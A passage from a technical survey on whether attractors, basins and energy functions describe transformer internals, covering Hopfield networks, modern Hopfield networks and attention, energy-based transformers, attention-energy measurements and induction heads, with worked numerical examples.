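# Attractors and energy landscapes inside transformers as tools for interpretability

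## What attractors, basins and energy functions are, and where a transformer could have them

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, the physicist John Hopfield (1982) described a network of on-off units that stores patterns. When the network starts from a corrupted copy of a stored pattern, its units change one at a time until it reaches the original, and then it stops changing. The end point is an attractor, the starting points that lead there form its basin, and a quantity called energy falls along the way. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output, researchers now use the same three terms for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Some of these uses are exact mathematics, others are analogies, and a few only give a new name to an average.

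Interpretability researchers have a practical reason to distinguish real basins from loose uses of the word, which don't by themselves support measurements or predictions. If a fact or a persona really sat in a basin, researchers could measure how far an activation is from the basin's edge, and predict how strong a push would move it out and where it would end up.

### The parts of a transformer

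A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Inside, the model keeps one vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model learned in training, and every layer then adds something to it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Leaving aside position information and a rescaling step, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the work of one layer as a plain addition:

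$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention adds, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward part adds. An activation is the value of the residual stream or another internal vector at one layer and one token.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side. A head multiplies the residual-stream vectors by three learned matrices and so gets a query, a key and a value for every token. To update token $i$, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including $i$, divides by the square root of the key's length (the number of entries in it), and passes the resulting scores through the softmax function:

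$$\text{softmax}(z)_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The queries and keys determine the scores, and the head uses the resulting weights to average the values. It then multiplies this average by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of token $i$.

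The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every vocabulary entry. The software divides the logits by the temperature and applies softmax to get the next-token probabilities. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, and as it approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one.

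*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of a transformer pass information across layers and positions. The vectors of all tokens at one layer therefore determine everything the later layers compute. A single token's vector is not enough, because attention also draws on other tokens.

### States, rules and basins

A state is the full set of values that describe a system at one moment. An update rule $F$ turns each state $s_t$ into the next state, $s_{t+1} = F(s_t)$. A fixed point is a state $s$ that the rule does not change, so $F(s) = s$.

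Repeatedly squaring a number has two fixed points, 0 and 1, which squaring leaves unchanged. A sequence that starts at 0.9 continues 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and approaches 0, while one that starts at 1.1 grows without limit. Only 0 is an attractor, which is a state (or set of states) that the process approaches from a range of nearby starting points and returns to after small disturbances. Any small disturbance at 1 moves the process away permanently. The basin of 0 is the set of starting points that lead to it, here every number between −1 and 1, and the fixed point at 1 lies on its boundary.

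*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. This set can be a single point, a cycle, a ring or surface of stable states, or a bounded region of chaotic motion. A metastable state looks like an attractor because the process stays there for a long time, but the process eventually leaves.

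An energy function assigns a number to each state, and that number never rises as the process runs. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) uses the common picture of a ball rolling downhill in a landscape where the valleys are the memories. The picture is useful, but it depends on a proof that the number never rises. Many processes have attractors but no known energy function.

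### A network of four units

Hopfield's network shows all of these notions in a form small enough to check by hand. Each unit is either +1 or −1 (the original paper used 1 and 0). To store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), set the weight between units $i$ and $j$ to the product of their two values in the pattern, and set the weight from each unit to itself to zero:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

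A positive weight favours agreement between two units and a negative weight favours disagreement. To store several patterns, one adds up their weight matrices. The update rule picks one unit at a time, computes its input $h_i = \sum_j J_{ij} s_j$, and sets the unit to the sign of that input. The energy is

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

which amounts to counting −1 for each pair of units that fits its weight and +1 for each pair that does not.

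Flipping the first unit of the stored pattern gives the starting state (−1, 1, −1, −1). The three pairs that include unit 1 no longer match the signs of their weights, while the other three still do, so the energy is 0. The input to unit 1 is $1 \cdot 1 + (-1)(-1) + (-1)(-1) = 3$, which is positive, so the unit flips to +1. This restores the stored pattern, in which all six pairs match, and lowers the energy to −6. Updating unit 2, 3 or 4 first would change nothing, because each already has the same sign as its input.

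The mirror image (−1, −1, 1, 1) is an attractor too, although nobody stored it. Flipping every sign leaves each product $s_i s_j$ unchanged, so its energy is also −6 and every unit again agrees with its input. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, rewrite the energy as minus the squared overlap between the state and the stored patterns, and a square cannot tell a pattern from its negative. With four units the whole landscape has only sixteen states:

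| Units that differ from the stored pattern | Number of states | Energy | Where the process ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 | stored pattern |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | stored pattern |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | either one, depending on which unit updates first |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | mirror image |
| 4 | 1 | −6 | mirror image |

The six halfway states form a ridge between two basins, and what happens from there depends on the update rule. In (1, −1, 1, −1), every unit disagrees with its input. Updating one unit moves the state off the ridge to one side. Updating all four at once gives (−1, 1, −1, 1), and updating all four again restores the original state. The process then alternates between these two states forever at an energy of 2 and never reaches a valley, even though the weights and the energy formula are the same.

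*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) gives the conditions for the proof that energy never rises. When one unit changes from $s_i$ to $s_i'$, the energy changes by $-(s_i' - s_i)h_i$, which cannot be positive if the new value has the sign of $h_i$. This step requires symmetric weights (the influence of $i$ on $j$ equals that of $j$ on $i$) and units that update one at a time. Hopfield found that a network can often settle without symmetry. In simulations of 30 units with random asymmetric weights, a stable state was the most common outcome. For one such set of weights, all 50 trials finished in one of two or three end states. Occasionally a network went into a cycle or wandered within a small region. A network without an energy function is therefore not guaranteed to settle, but it may still have attractors.

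Storage has a limit. Hopfield's simulations put it at about 0.15 patterns per unit. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, then derived a value of 0.138, usually rounded to 0.14, for a very large network holding random, unrelated patterns. At that load each recalled pattern has about 1.5% of its units wrong. A user who insists on flawless recall of the patterns must stay below roughly $N/(2\ln N)$ for $N$ units, which for 1,000 units means about 72 patterns instead of 138. (The value of 0.138 holds only for very large networks. Applied to four units, it would allow about half a pattern.)

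Even below the limit, the energy function has minima that don't correspond to any stored pattern. Hopfield stored five patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Some such states are blends, in which each unit takes the majority value across three stored patterns. Similarly, a process in a language model that settles into a stable state has not necessarily retrieved a memory.

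### What counts as a step in a transformer

To treat a transformer as a process, we have to define what counts as one step. Researchers use three time axes, and each differs from Hopfield's setting in its own way.

On the layer axis, one step is one layer. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes it as $x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the rule $f^{\ell}$ changes at every step, and layer 13 may greatly change a vector that layer 12 leaves alone. The process is also short, between 6 and about 100 steps. A Hopfield network runs until it stops changing, but a ten-layer transformer, as Krotov and colleagues note, must produce its answer after ten steps whether or not it has settled. Farid concludes that long-run concepts such as attractors need finite-time versions here. A few architectures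 apply one block of layers repeatedly, so the rule is the same on each pass through the block.

On the token axis, one step is one generated token. This looks more promising because the weights are the same at every step. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, follow the newest token's activation at a fixed layer from one generated token to the next and call the result a horizontal trajectory, as opposed to the vertical one through the layers. However, sampling adds randomness at every step, and the chosen token becomes new input. Always taking the top token removes the randomness, but the text still grows. The true state is the whole context, so the process never returns to an earlier state, even when the model repeats the same phrase forever. Farid observes that claims about loops are really claims about the last few tokens.

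*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) posits one basin for correct answers and one for hallucinated answers in the space of residual-stream states at a single layer, with one generation step as the "effective" update rule. Strictly speaking, no such rule exists, because one token's vector does not determine the next one without the rest of the context. The approximation may still be good, but that has to be tested by experiment because the formula cannot establish it.

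On the turn axis, one step is a whole reply in a conversation, and the update rule includes the software around the model. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed the output of GPT-4o mini back to it for 30 steps and compared loops that append each reply to a transcript with loops that replace the old text with the new. The dynamics were very different even though the model was the same. Randomness is large on this axis as well. In the append setting, two undisturbed runs of the same prompt finished in different groups of end states about 35% of the time. In ordinary use, a person types something new at every turn, so the process never runs by itself.

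Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since no brain circuit is cut off from the rest of the brain. Khona and Fiete count a circuit as "effectively autonomous" while its input is steady and does not favour one candidate attractor over another. A model talking to itself comes fairly close to meeting that standard, unlike one answering a user.

### Two landscapes that are easy to confuse

The loss landscape was well known in machine learning before anyone asked about energies inside transformers. Each point in it is a complete set of weights, and the height is the model's prediction error on its training data. Training moves the weights roughly downhill in small steps, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size.

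Here, an energy landscape is defined over a network's activations, with the weights fixed. Each point is a state of the running network, and moving through the landscape is recall. In the four-unit example, choosing $J$ is learning and flipping units is recall. Changing $J$ reshapes every valley, so each point in the loss landscape, meaning each setting of the weights, has its own energy landscape, if it has one at all. Language models are trained to minimise a loss, but that gives no reason to think their activations minimise anything when the model runs.

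A third use of the word energy comes from softmax, which has the same form as the formula physicists use for the probability of a state with a given energy. A token's negative logit can therefore be called its energy, as Farid does. This relabelling is legitimate but uninformative, since any set of positive probabilities fits the formula, and it does not give a quantity that falls from step to step. The case for an energy function is stronger in attention, which has the same form as the update rule of the modern Hopfield network, a later associative memory with continuous states. That network has an energy that provably decreases.

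### Four tests for an attractor

Authors differ a good deal in what they ask of the word. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) computes the attractor of a concept as the average activation of many example texts at one layer. Any collection of vectors has an average, so the computation by itself cannot show that anything is attracted. Four tests separate the stronger claims from the weaker ones:

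1. A rule repeats. There is a stated time axis, and the same rule applies at each step, at least approximately.
2. Different starting points converge on the same state or set of states.
3. After a small push, the process returns.
4. There is a boundary, and a push beyond it leads somewhere else.

The four-unit network passes all of these tests. It returns to the stored pattern after one unit is flipped, but after three are flipped it settles into the pattern with all four units reversed.

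Convergence and recovery are easier to measure than a repeating rule, but they aren't enough to show that a system has an attractor. Khona and Fiete explain that a one-way projection, in which one group of neurons feeds another without any loop, can also map many inputs to a few states and remove disturbances. A single transformer layer could do the same by adding to the residual stream a vector that cancels a push along some direction. The push would be gone after one step, without any attractor being involved. In the brain, the deciding evidence is that the same set of states persists over time, across very different conditions and after the input has gone. The warning applies fully to transformers, which run one way from layer to layer.

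The boundary test is needed because a process that ends in the same place from every start has an attractor but can't serve as a memory, since its end point carries no information about where it began. Researchers must also be careful about what they count as a push. In Kaplanski's replace loops, injected text moved nearly every run to a new end state because the injected text became the state. When Kaplanski showed the model the same text without writing it into the loop, the rate fell to between 12% and 32%. In the append loops, undisturbed runs already diverged 35% of the time, so a push has an effect only if it raises that rate.

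### What would make the view useful

A claim can pass all four tests and still not help anyone understand or control a model. It becomes a useful tool if it predicts cases that weren't used to develop it, beats a simpler baseline at the same task, or supports an intervention that changes the model's behaviour as intended. Papers most often leave out the baseline comparison. For instance, a hallucination detector based on distance to a basin should do better than one based on the probability the model assigns to its own answer.

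GPT-2 and Pythia, two small open model families, tend to repeat a phrase endlessly at low temperature. Farid treats such a loop as an energy well, and the gap between the logit of the repeated token and that of its best competitor as the height of the barrier around it. The chance of leaving the loop should then fall exponentially with the gap divided by the temperature. It did in twelve GPT-2 loops, with slopes within 5% to 12% of the measured gaps. Part of this result follows from softmax alone, which sets the odds between two tokens in the same way. Less obviously, the barrier grows as the loop continues and then levels off, so the temperature needed to escape depends on how long the model may keep generating.

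Farid then used this analysis to build three controllers. One raises the temperature when a loop begins, one rolls the text back to where the loop started, and one adjusts the temperature by feedback. All three removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid thinks this is because the repeated text stays in the context and keeps pulling the model back into the loop, while the controllers act only on the randomness of sampling.

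## Attention as one step of energy minimisation

In BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in masked words, an attention head compares a query of 64 numbers with the keys of up to 512 tokens. A Hopfield network of 64 units could store only about nine random patterns, so to describe attention as memory retrieval, we need an associative memory with a much larger capacity.

### Making room for more patterns

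Apart from constants, Hopfield's energy is minus the sum of the squared overlaps between the state and the stored patterns. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield replaced the square with a steeper function $F$ and called the result dense associative memory:

$$E = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{K} F(\xi^{\mu}\cdot\sigma)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the state of $D$ units, each +1 or −1, and $\xi^{\mu}$ is one of $K$ stored patterns. Setting $F(x) = x^2$ gives the original network. With a higher power $x^n$, the pattern closest to the state dominates the sum and the others interfere less.

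Krotov and colleagues derive the gain in capacity by starting the network at a stored pattern and checking whether any unit would flip. That pattern pushes every unit towards its present value with a strength of about $D^{n-1}$. The other patterns push at random, and their combined push has mean zero and variance $(2n-3)!!\,K D^{n-1}$, where the double factorial is the product of the odd numbers up to $2n-3$. The pattern is stable while its own push is larger than the typical size of the random one, so $K$ can grow in proportion to $D^{n-1}$. *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons* (Ota and Taki, 2026) calculates the constant for very large networks. For $n = 4$ the limit is $0.0132\,D^3$, which for 1,000 units means about 13 million patterns instead of 138.

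A 2017 extension by Demircigil and others set $F(x) = e^x$ and reached a capacity of $2^{D/2}$ patterns for $D$ units. At that load the basins of attraction shrink to nothing, so the network stays at a stored pattern if it starts there but may not repair a damaged one. If the network must repair patterns with a quarter of their units wrong, the capacity for 100 units falls from about $10^{15}$ patterns to about 700, according to a formula that holds strictly only for very large networks.

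### From the energy to softmax

The states in these networks were still lists of +1 and −1. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to vectors of ordinary real numbers, which gives the modern Hopfield network. Write the $N$ stored patterns $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as the columns of a matrix $X$, and call the state $\xi$. The energy is

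$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot\xi} \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\,\xi\cdot\xi \;+\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log N + \frac{1}{2}M^2$$

where $M$ is the length of the longest pattern. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so the first term is low when the state closely matches at least one pattern. The second term prevents the state from lowering its energy simply by growing longer. The last two terms don't depend on the state and only keep the energy from going below zero. The number $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the best match dominates.

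The update follows from the first two terms. Differentiating the log-sum-exp gives the softmax-weighted average of the patterns, $X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^{T}\xi)$. The first term of the energy is concave (it curves downwards everywhere), so its tangent at the current state never lies below it. Replacing the term with this tangent turns the whole energy into a simple bowl, and the bottom of the bowl is at

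$$\xi_{\text{new}} = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^{T}\xi)$$

The bowl touches the true energy at the old state and lies on or above it everywhere else, so moving to the bottom of the bowl can't raise the true energy. Repeating the update makes the energy converge, although the end point may be a saddle point instead of a minimum.

This is very close to what an attention head computes:

| Modern Hopfield network | Attention head |
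|---|---|
| state $\xi$ | query |
| stored patterns $x_i$ | keys |
| inverse temperature $\beta$ | 1 divided by the square root of the key's length |
| softmax weights | attention weights |
| weighted average of the patterns | weighted average of the values |

The first four rows match exactly, but the last doesn't because an attention head averages values, while the Hopfield update averages patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues remove this difference by multiplying the Hopfield result by one more matrix, which is not part of the energy.

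### Two stored patterns

For the stored patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the query (0.6, 0.4), the similarities are the two coordinates of the query. At $\beta = 10$ the scores are 6 and 4, and softmax puts 0.88 of the weight on the first pattern, so the new state is (0.88, 0.12). A second step raises that weight to 0.9995. The energy falls from 0.217 to 0.083 after the first step and to 0.069 after the second.

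At $\beta = 1$, repeated steps instead move the same query towards the average, (0.5, 0.5). The first step gives (0.55, 0.45) and the second gives about (0.525, 0.475).

To find where the behaviour changes, let $d$ be the first coordinate minus the second. After one step the coordinates are the two softmax weights, so

$$d_{\text{new}} = \frac{e^{\beta a} - e^{\beta b}}{e^{\beta a} + e^{\beta b}} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta d}{2}\right)$$

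where $a$ and $b$ are the old coordinates and $d = a - b$. Near zero, $\tanh(z)$ is almost equal to $z$, so each step multiplies a small difference by about $\beta/2$. Below $\beta = 2$ the difference shrinks at every step and the only attractor is the average. The same is true at exactly 2, but the approach is very slow. Above 2 a small difference grows, the average becomes a boundary, and each pattern has its own basin. The attractors are not quite the stored patterns. At $\beta = 3$ they lie at about (0.93, 0.07) and (0.07, 0.93).

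*Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (Alswaidan and Varner, 2026) gives a general form of this condition. The energy is a single bowl whenever $\beta\sigma_{\max}^2 < 2$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $X$ (the largest factor by which $X$ can stretch a vector). In the example $\sigma_{\max} = 1$, so the threshold is again $\beta = 2$.

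They also calculate that, for random patterns of length 1, attention should change from diffuse to concentrated at a critical $\beta$ that grows like the square root of the dimension, which suggests a value near 8 for 64 dimensions. In their simulation with 16 such patterns, the change occurred between about 5 and 10. The theory makes good predictions when the memory is fixed, the keys and values are the same, and the update repeats.

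### How well separated the patterns must be

Ramsauer and colleagues count a pattern as stored if there is a sphere around it, overlapping no other pattern's sphere, from which every start converges to a single fixed point inside. For random patterns of equal length in $d$ dimensions, they prove that with probability $1 - p$ the network can store at least

$$N \geq \sqrt{p}\; c^{(d-1)/4}$$

patterns, where $c$ depends on $\beta$, $p$, the dimension and the length of the patterns. This grows exponentially with the dimension, but the guaranteed numbers start out small. Their two worked cases have $c = 3.15$ in 20 dimensions and $c = 1.37$ in 75 dimensions, both with $p = 0.001$. Putting these into the formula gives about 7 and 11 patterns. The true capacity may be much higher, since the formula is only a lower bound.

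Equal length is an important condition. Ota and Taki study patterns with normally distributed entries, whose lengths vary, in a network subject to random noise. At exponential load, a few unusually long patterns are more favourable end states than a typical pattern, which is then only metastable in the ordinary sense. The keys of a trained transformer need not have equal lengths either.

Retrieval in one step has a condition of its own. Define the separation of pattern $i$ as its similarity to itself minus its highest similarity to any other pattern:

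$$\Delta_i = x_i\cdot x_i - \max_{j\neq i} x_i\cdot x_j$$

One update multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most

$$2\beta N (N-1) M^2\, e^{-\beta(\Delta_i - 2rM)}$$

where $r$ is the distance from the pattern to the query or to the fixed point, whichever is larger. This factor becomes tiny at high $\beta$ only if $\Delta_i$ exceeds $2rM$, so the query must already be close to a pattern that stands well clear of its rivals.

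The two-pattern example doesn't meet this condition. Its separation is 1, the query is 0.57 from the first pattern, and $2rM$ is 1.13. At $\beta = 10$ the bound allows the distance to grow about 150-fold, yet two steps retrieve the pattern almost perfectly. Retrieval can therefore succeed even when the condition isn't met.

### What BERT's heads looked like

The theory distinguishes three kinds of fixed point. One lies near a single pattern, another near the average of all patterns, and the third near the average of a group of similar patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues call the third a metastable state, although in their network it can be a genuine attractor.

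They then sorted the heads of a trained BERT model with twelve layers. For each token they counted the smallest number of attention weights that add up to 0.90, and they classified every head by the median of this count. With 512 tokens the classes work out as follows:

| Class | Tokens needed for 90% of attention | Where the class was common |
|---|---|---|
| I | more than 256 | first layers |
| II | 65 to 256 | layers 3 to 5 |
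| III | 17 to 64 | layers 10 to 12 |
| IV | 16 or fewer | layers 6 to 8 |

To find out which heads needed their attention patterns, the team set $\beta$ to zero in one layer at a time, which makes every head in that layer take a plain average. Doing this in the first layer hardly affected predictions on about 500 sequences, but doing it in the last layers did much more damage. They also trained a smaller BERT whose first-layer heads used fixed bell-shaped weights over positions, with two learned numbers per position and no queries or keys. It performed nearly as well as the original. At the size of the standard BERT, such a head needs about 95 times fewer parameters to compute its weights.

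During training, heads in the small model averaged broadly for the first 9,000 updates. Most then switched to narrower classes just as the model's error dropped sharply. The last layers kept changing after that and moved towards class III, so the team suggested that these heads collect information for the task.

These observations about BERT are useful, but they provide little support for attractors. The count comes from a single softmax, and nobody repeated the update to see where the query would settle. In the two-pattern example at $\beta = 10$, the first step puts 0.88 of the weight on one pattern, so reaching 0.90 takes both patterns and the count is 2. But repeating the update leads to a single pattern. The count measures how widely a head spreads its attention, and a researcher can measure that, or replace a head with an average, without an energy function.

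The classes also transfer poorly to current models because their boundaries are fractions of the text length. In a context of 100,000 tokens, a head that spreads its attention over 3,000 tokens would fall into class IV, together with heads that focus on a single token.

### Where the equivalence stops

The proof that the energy falls relies on several premises, and an ordinary transformer violates some of them.

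An attention head can repeat the Hopfield update only if its keys equal its values. The update returns an average of the same patterns it compared with the state, so its output can serve as the next state. A normal head finds a token by its key and returns its value, which comes from a separate learned matrix. *Tree Attention* (2024) calls this a hetero-associative lookup, in which a cue retrieves a different kind of item, as a face retrieves a name. Ramsauer and colleagues write the values as the keys times a further matrix, but this works only if the values use no information that the key matrix discards. It would not cover a head that finds a token by its position and returns its meaning. Such a head can still be described as a lookup, and the study of retrieval heads, which copy earlier text, is unaffected. However, its output can't serve as the next state, so there is no second step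 and no basin of attraction.

It is possible to write ordinary attention as the gradient of some function. *Tree Attention* does so by introducing an extra variable $\zeta$, called the source. For a query $q$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$, a function of this kind is

$$F(\zeta) = \log\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j + \zeta\cdot v_j}$$

and its gradient with respect to $\zeta$, taken at $\zeta = 0$, is the attention output. However, $\zeta$ is not the state of the network. The formula is a convenient way to organise the computation, but it doesn't show that any activation moves downhill.

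*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) treats the residual stream itself as the state. It shows that adding attention's output to the stream is exactly one gradient step on an energy if, in each head, the key matrix equals the value matrix and the output matrix is the transpose of the query matrix. This energy has a log-sum-exp term for each head but no counterpart to $\frac{1}{2}\xi\cdot\xi$, so it can fall without limit as the state vector grows longer in a suitable direction. Even with these weights, then, the result shows only that attention takes a gradient step down the energy, not that the energy has a minimum.

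Xu and colleagues trained language models of hundreds of millions of parameters with these tied layers and found that they could match ordinary Llama-style models, so the constraint seems to do little harm to performance at that size. But a model trained without the constraint has four separate matrices per head, and nothing in its training makes them equal in pairs.

Several heads can share one energy function, the sum of their individual energies, when the weights are tied. Causal masking, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, is harder to accommodate. The newest token can have its own energy if we hold the earlier tokens fixed. Hopfield's proof does not cover the whole sequence, however, because it requires symmetric weights, and earlier tokens influence later ones without being influenced in return. Rotary position encoding, which Llama models use, adds a further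 complication because it makes the effective matrices depend on the positions of both tokens. Xu and colleagues used a simpler position scheme instead.

The last premise is that the memory stays fixed while the update repeats. But a transformer layer applies attention only once, and the next layer has new matrices and computes its keys from tokens that have since changed. A single step may be enough when patterns are well separated, as in heads that concentrate on very few tokens. However, Ramsauer and colleagues describe convergence as slow for states that average many patterns, so a single step can't be enough for all the heads they sorted.

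### Building a transformer that does have an energy

In *Energy Transformer*, Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023) instead chose an energy first and derived the layer from it. Their model processes images and graphs, treating each image patch or graph node as a token. The attention part of its energy is a sum of log-sum-exp terms, one for each combination of token and head, and the model updates all tokens at the same time.

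Each token now appears in the energy twice, once through its query and once through its key. For a single head, the downhill direction for token $A$ is therefore a sum of two terms:

$$\sum_{C\neq A} a_{AC}\, W_Q^{T} k_C \;+\; \sum_{C\neq A} a_{CA}\, W_K^{T} q_C$$

Here $a_{AC}$ is the attention weight from $A$ to $C$, $k_C$ and $q_C$ are the key and query of $C$, and $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the key and query matrices. The first term is normal attention with the value matrix replaced by a combination of the key and query matrices. The second term pulls $A$ towards the queries of the tokens that attend to it. Normal attention lacks this second term, without which the energy could rise as the keys move.

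The rest of the layer has to change too. The second matrix of the feed-forward part must be the transpose of the first, and this part must run alongside attention instead of after it. One repeated block replaces the stack of different layers. The normalisation step, which rescales each token, must have a derivative matrix that never reverses the downhill direction, and Hoover and colleagues show that layer normalisation meets this condition. They prove that, under these conditions, the energy falls in continuous time, which the computer approximates with small steps.

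In one test, half of the patches in each image were hidden, and the Energy Transformer filled in plausible content after running its block for 12 steps. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), a review of this field, the model was competitive on image completion and on two graph tasks. On images, it needed far fewer parameters than a standard vision transformer.

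A model that generates text can't use this design unchanged, because the tokens that attend to $A$ come later in the text, and the second term would carry information backwards from words the model has yet to predict. NRGPT, an energy-based language model (Dehmamy et al., 2026), instead gives each token its own energy. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (Dotlačil and Takmaz, 2026) describes a version that applies one block six times and performs about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Under certain conditions, each token's energy falls and settles once the preceding tokens have settled. Training doesn't enforce those conditions, because the model also learns the matrix that sets its step size and direction. In practice the energy often falls from one step to the next, but this isn't guaranteed.

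### Attention energy as a measurement

A researcher can still put the queries and keys of an ordinary model into Ramsauer and colleagues' formula and see whether the resulting number is informative. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this for coherence illusions in Dutch. In one of the stories, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. "Again" is wrong, but readers tend to miss the error because the text has already mentioned an apple.

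The first experiment used 36 sets of four such stories. The food named in the last sentence matched what Megan had eaten, what she had not eaten, both or neither. Takmaz and colleagues first measured surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word. All ten of their models, including several with 7 to 9 billion parameters, showed the illusion. In incoherent stories, "apple" had lower surprisal when it matched the food Megan had not eaten than when it matched neither food.

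They computed energy only in two Dutch GPT-2 models. They expected a good match in the context to give low energy and diffuse attention to give high energy. At the word before "apple", stories with one match had much lower energy than stories with two, especially in later layers. At "apple" itself, contrary to the expectation, stories with no match generally had the lowest energy, and stories with two matches, which are fully coherent, had the highest.

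With everything else fixed, another good match between the query and a key increases the log-sum-exp and so lowers the energy. The formula therefore doesn't support Takmaz and colleagues' suggestion that several matching keys raise the energy. The increase more likely comes from the terms for the length of the query and of the longest key, which can differ between stories for reasons unrelated to matching.

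Attention entropy is a simpler measure of how widely a head spreads its attention. It is 0 when all the weight is on one token and highest when every token gets the same weight. Dotlačil and Takmaz work out how it relates to energy. Let $s_j$ be the score of token $j$ before softmax and $p_j$ its attention weight. Since $\log p_j$ equals $s_j$ minus the log-sum-exp of all the scores,

$$\log\sum_j e^{s_j} = \sum_j p_j s_j + H(p)$$

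where $H(p)$ is the entropy. Attention energy is minus this quantity, up to scaling and the length terms. It therefore consists of the average score, which measures how well the keys match the query, and the entropy, both with a minus sign. More diffuse attention lowers the energy if the average score stays the same.

In the two-pattern example, the scores 6 and 4 have an attention-weighted average of 5.76 and an entropy of 0.37, which add up to 6.13. If the second score rises to 6, the average becomes 6 and the entropy 0.69, which add up to 6.69. The energy is therefore lower, even though attention is more diffuse.

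Energy includes the strength of the match, which entropy leaves out. This also makes energy harder to compare across texts. Adding 5 to every score lowers this part of the energy by 5 but does not change the attention weights, and so does not change the head's output. Two texts can therefore differ in energy even though the head treats them identically.

Dotlačil and Takmaz used NRGPT to test the added information against human reading. In a clause such as "the firemen that the residents called", English readers slow down at "the residents" and again at "called". Surprisal accounts for the first delay and attention entropy for the second. Across 24 sentence pairs, energy at the fifth of the model's six steps was higher at both points than in the easier wording, "the firemen that called the residents". Energy at the sixth step showed neither effect. Both results were driven by the average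 score, not entropy.

The evidence from longer texts is mixed. Dotlačil and Takmaz scored each combination of measures by how much it improved a basic statistical model. On 704,000 reading times from English stories, GPT-2 surprisal with energy scored 695, only slightly ahead of the same surprisal with entropy from all GPT-2 layers, at 686. On a smaller eye-tracking dataset, surprisal with entropy scored higher, at 540 to 487, but higher entropy went with faster reading, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Energy at the sixth step also had the opposite effect to the one predicted in two of the three datasets.

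A researcher can compute the average score from the queries and keys of any ordinary transformer, without an energy function. Dotlačil and Takmaz leave open whether it works as well there as in NRGPT. In such a model, it makes more sense to record the average score and the entropy separately than to add them into one energy, because a change in one can hide a change in the other.

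## Retrieval heads: attention that looks up earlier text

An attention head can look something up in the earlier text even where the Hopfield update can't be repeated. Some heads in trained language models do this so consistently that switching off a few dozen of them can leave the model unable to quote from its input. Researchers found these heads without using the theory of associative memory, so the heads are a fair test of what the theory adds.

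### Induction heads

If a text mentions "Maria Keller" and later "Maria" again, "Keller" is a good guess for the next word, even if this person never appeared in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies the heads that make such guesses and calls them induction heads. It defines them by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

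In small models this takes two heads in different layers. The first adds a record of the previous token to each token's residual stream, so the vector for "Keller" also records that "Maria" came before it. The second, the induction head, includes this record in its keys, so the query from the new "Maria" matches the key of "Keller", and the head copies "Keller" into the prediction. Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models do the same with approximate matches.

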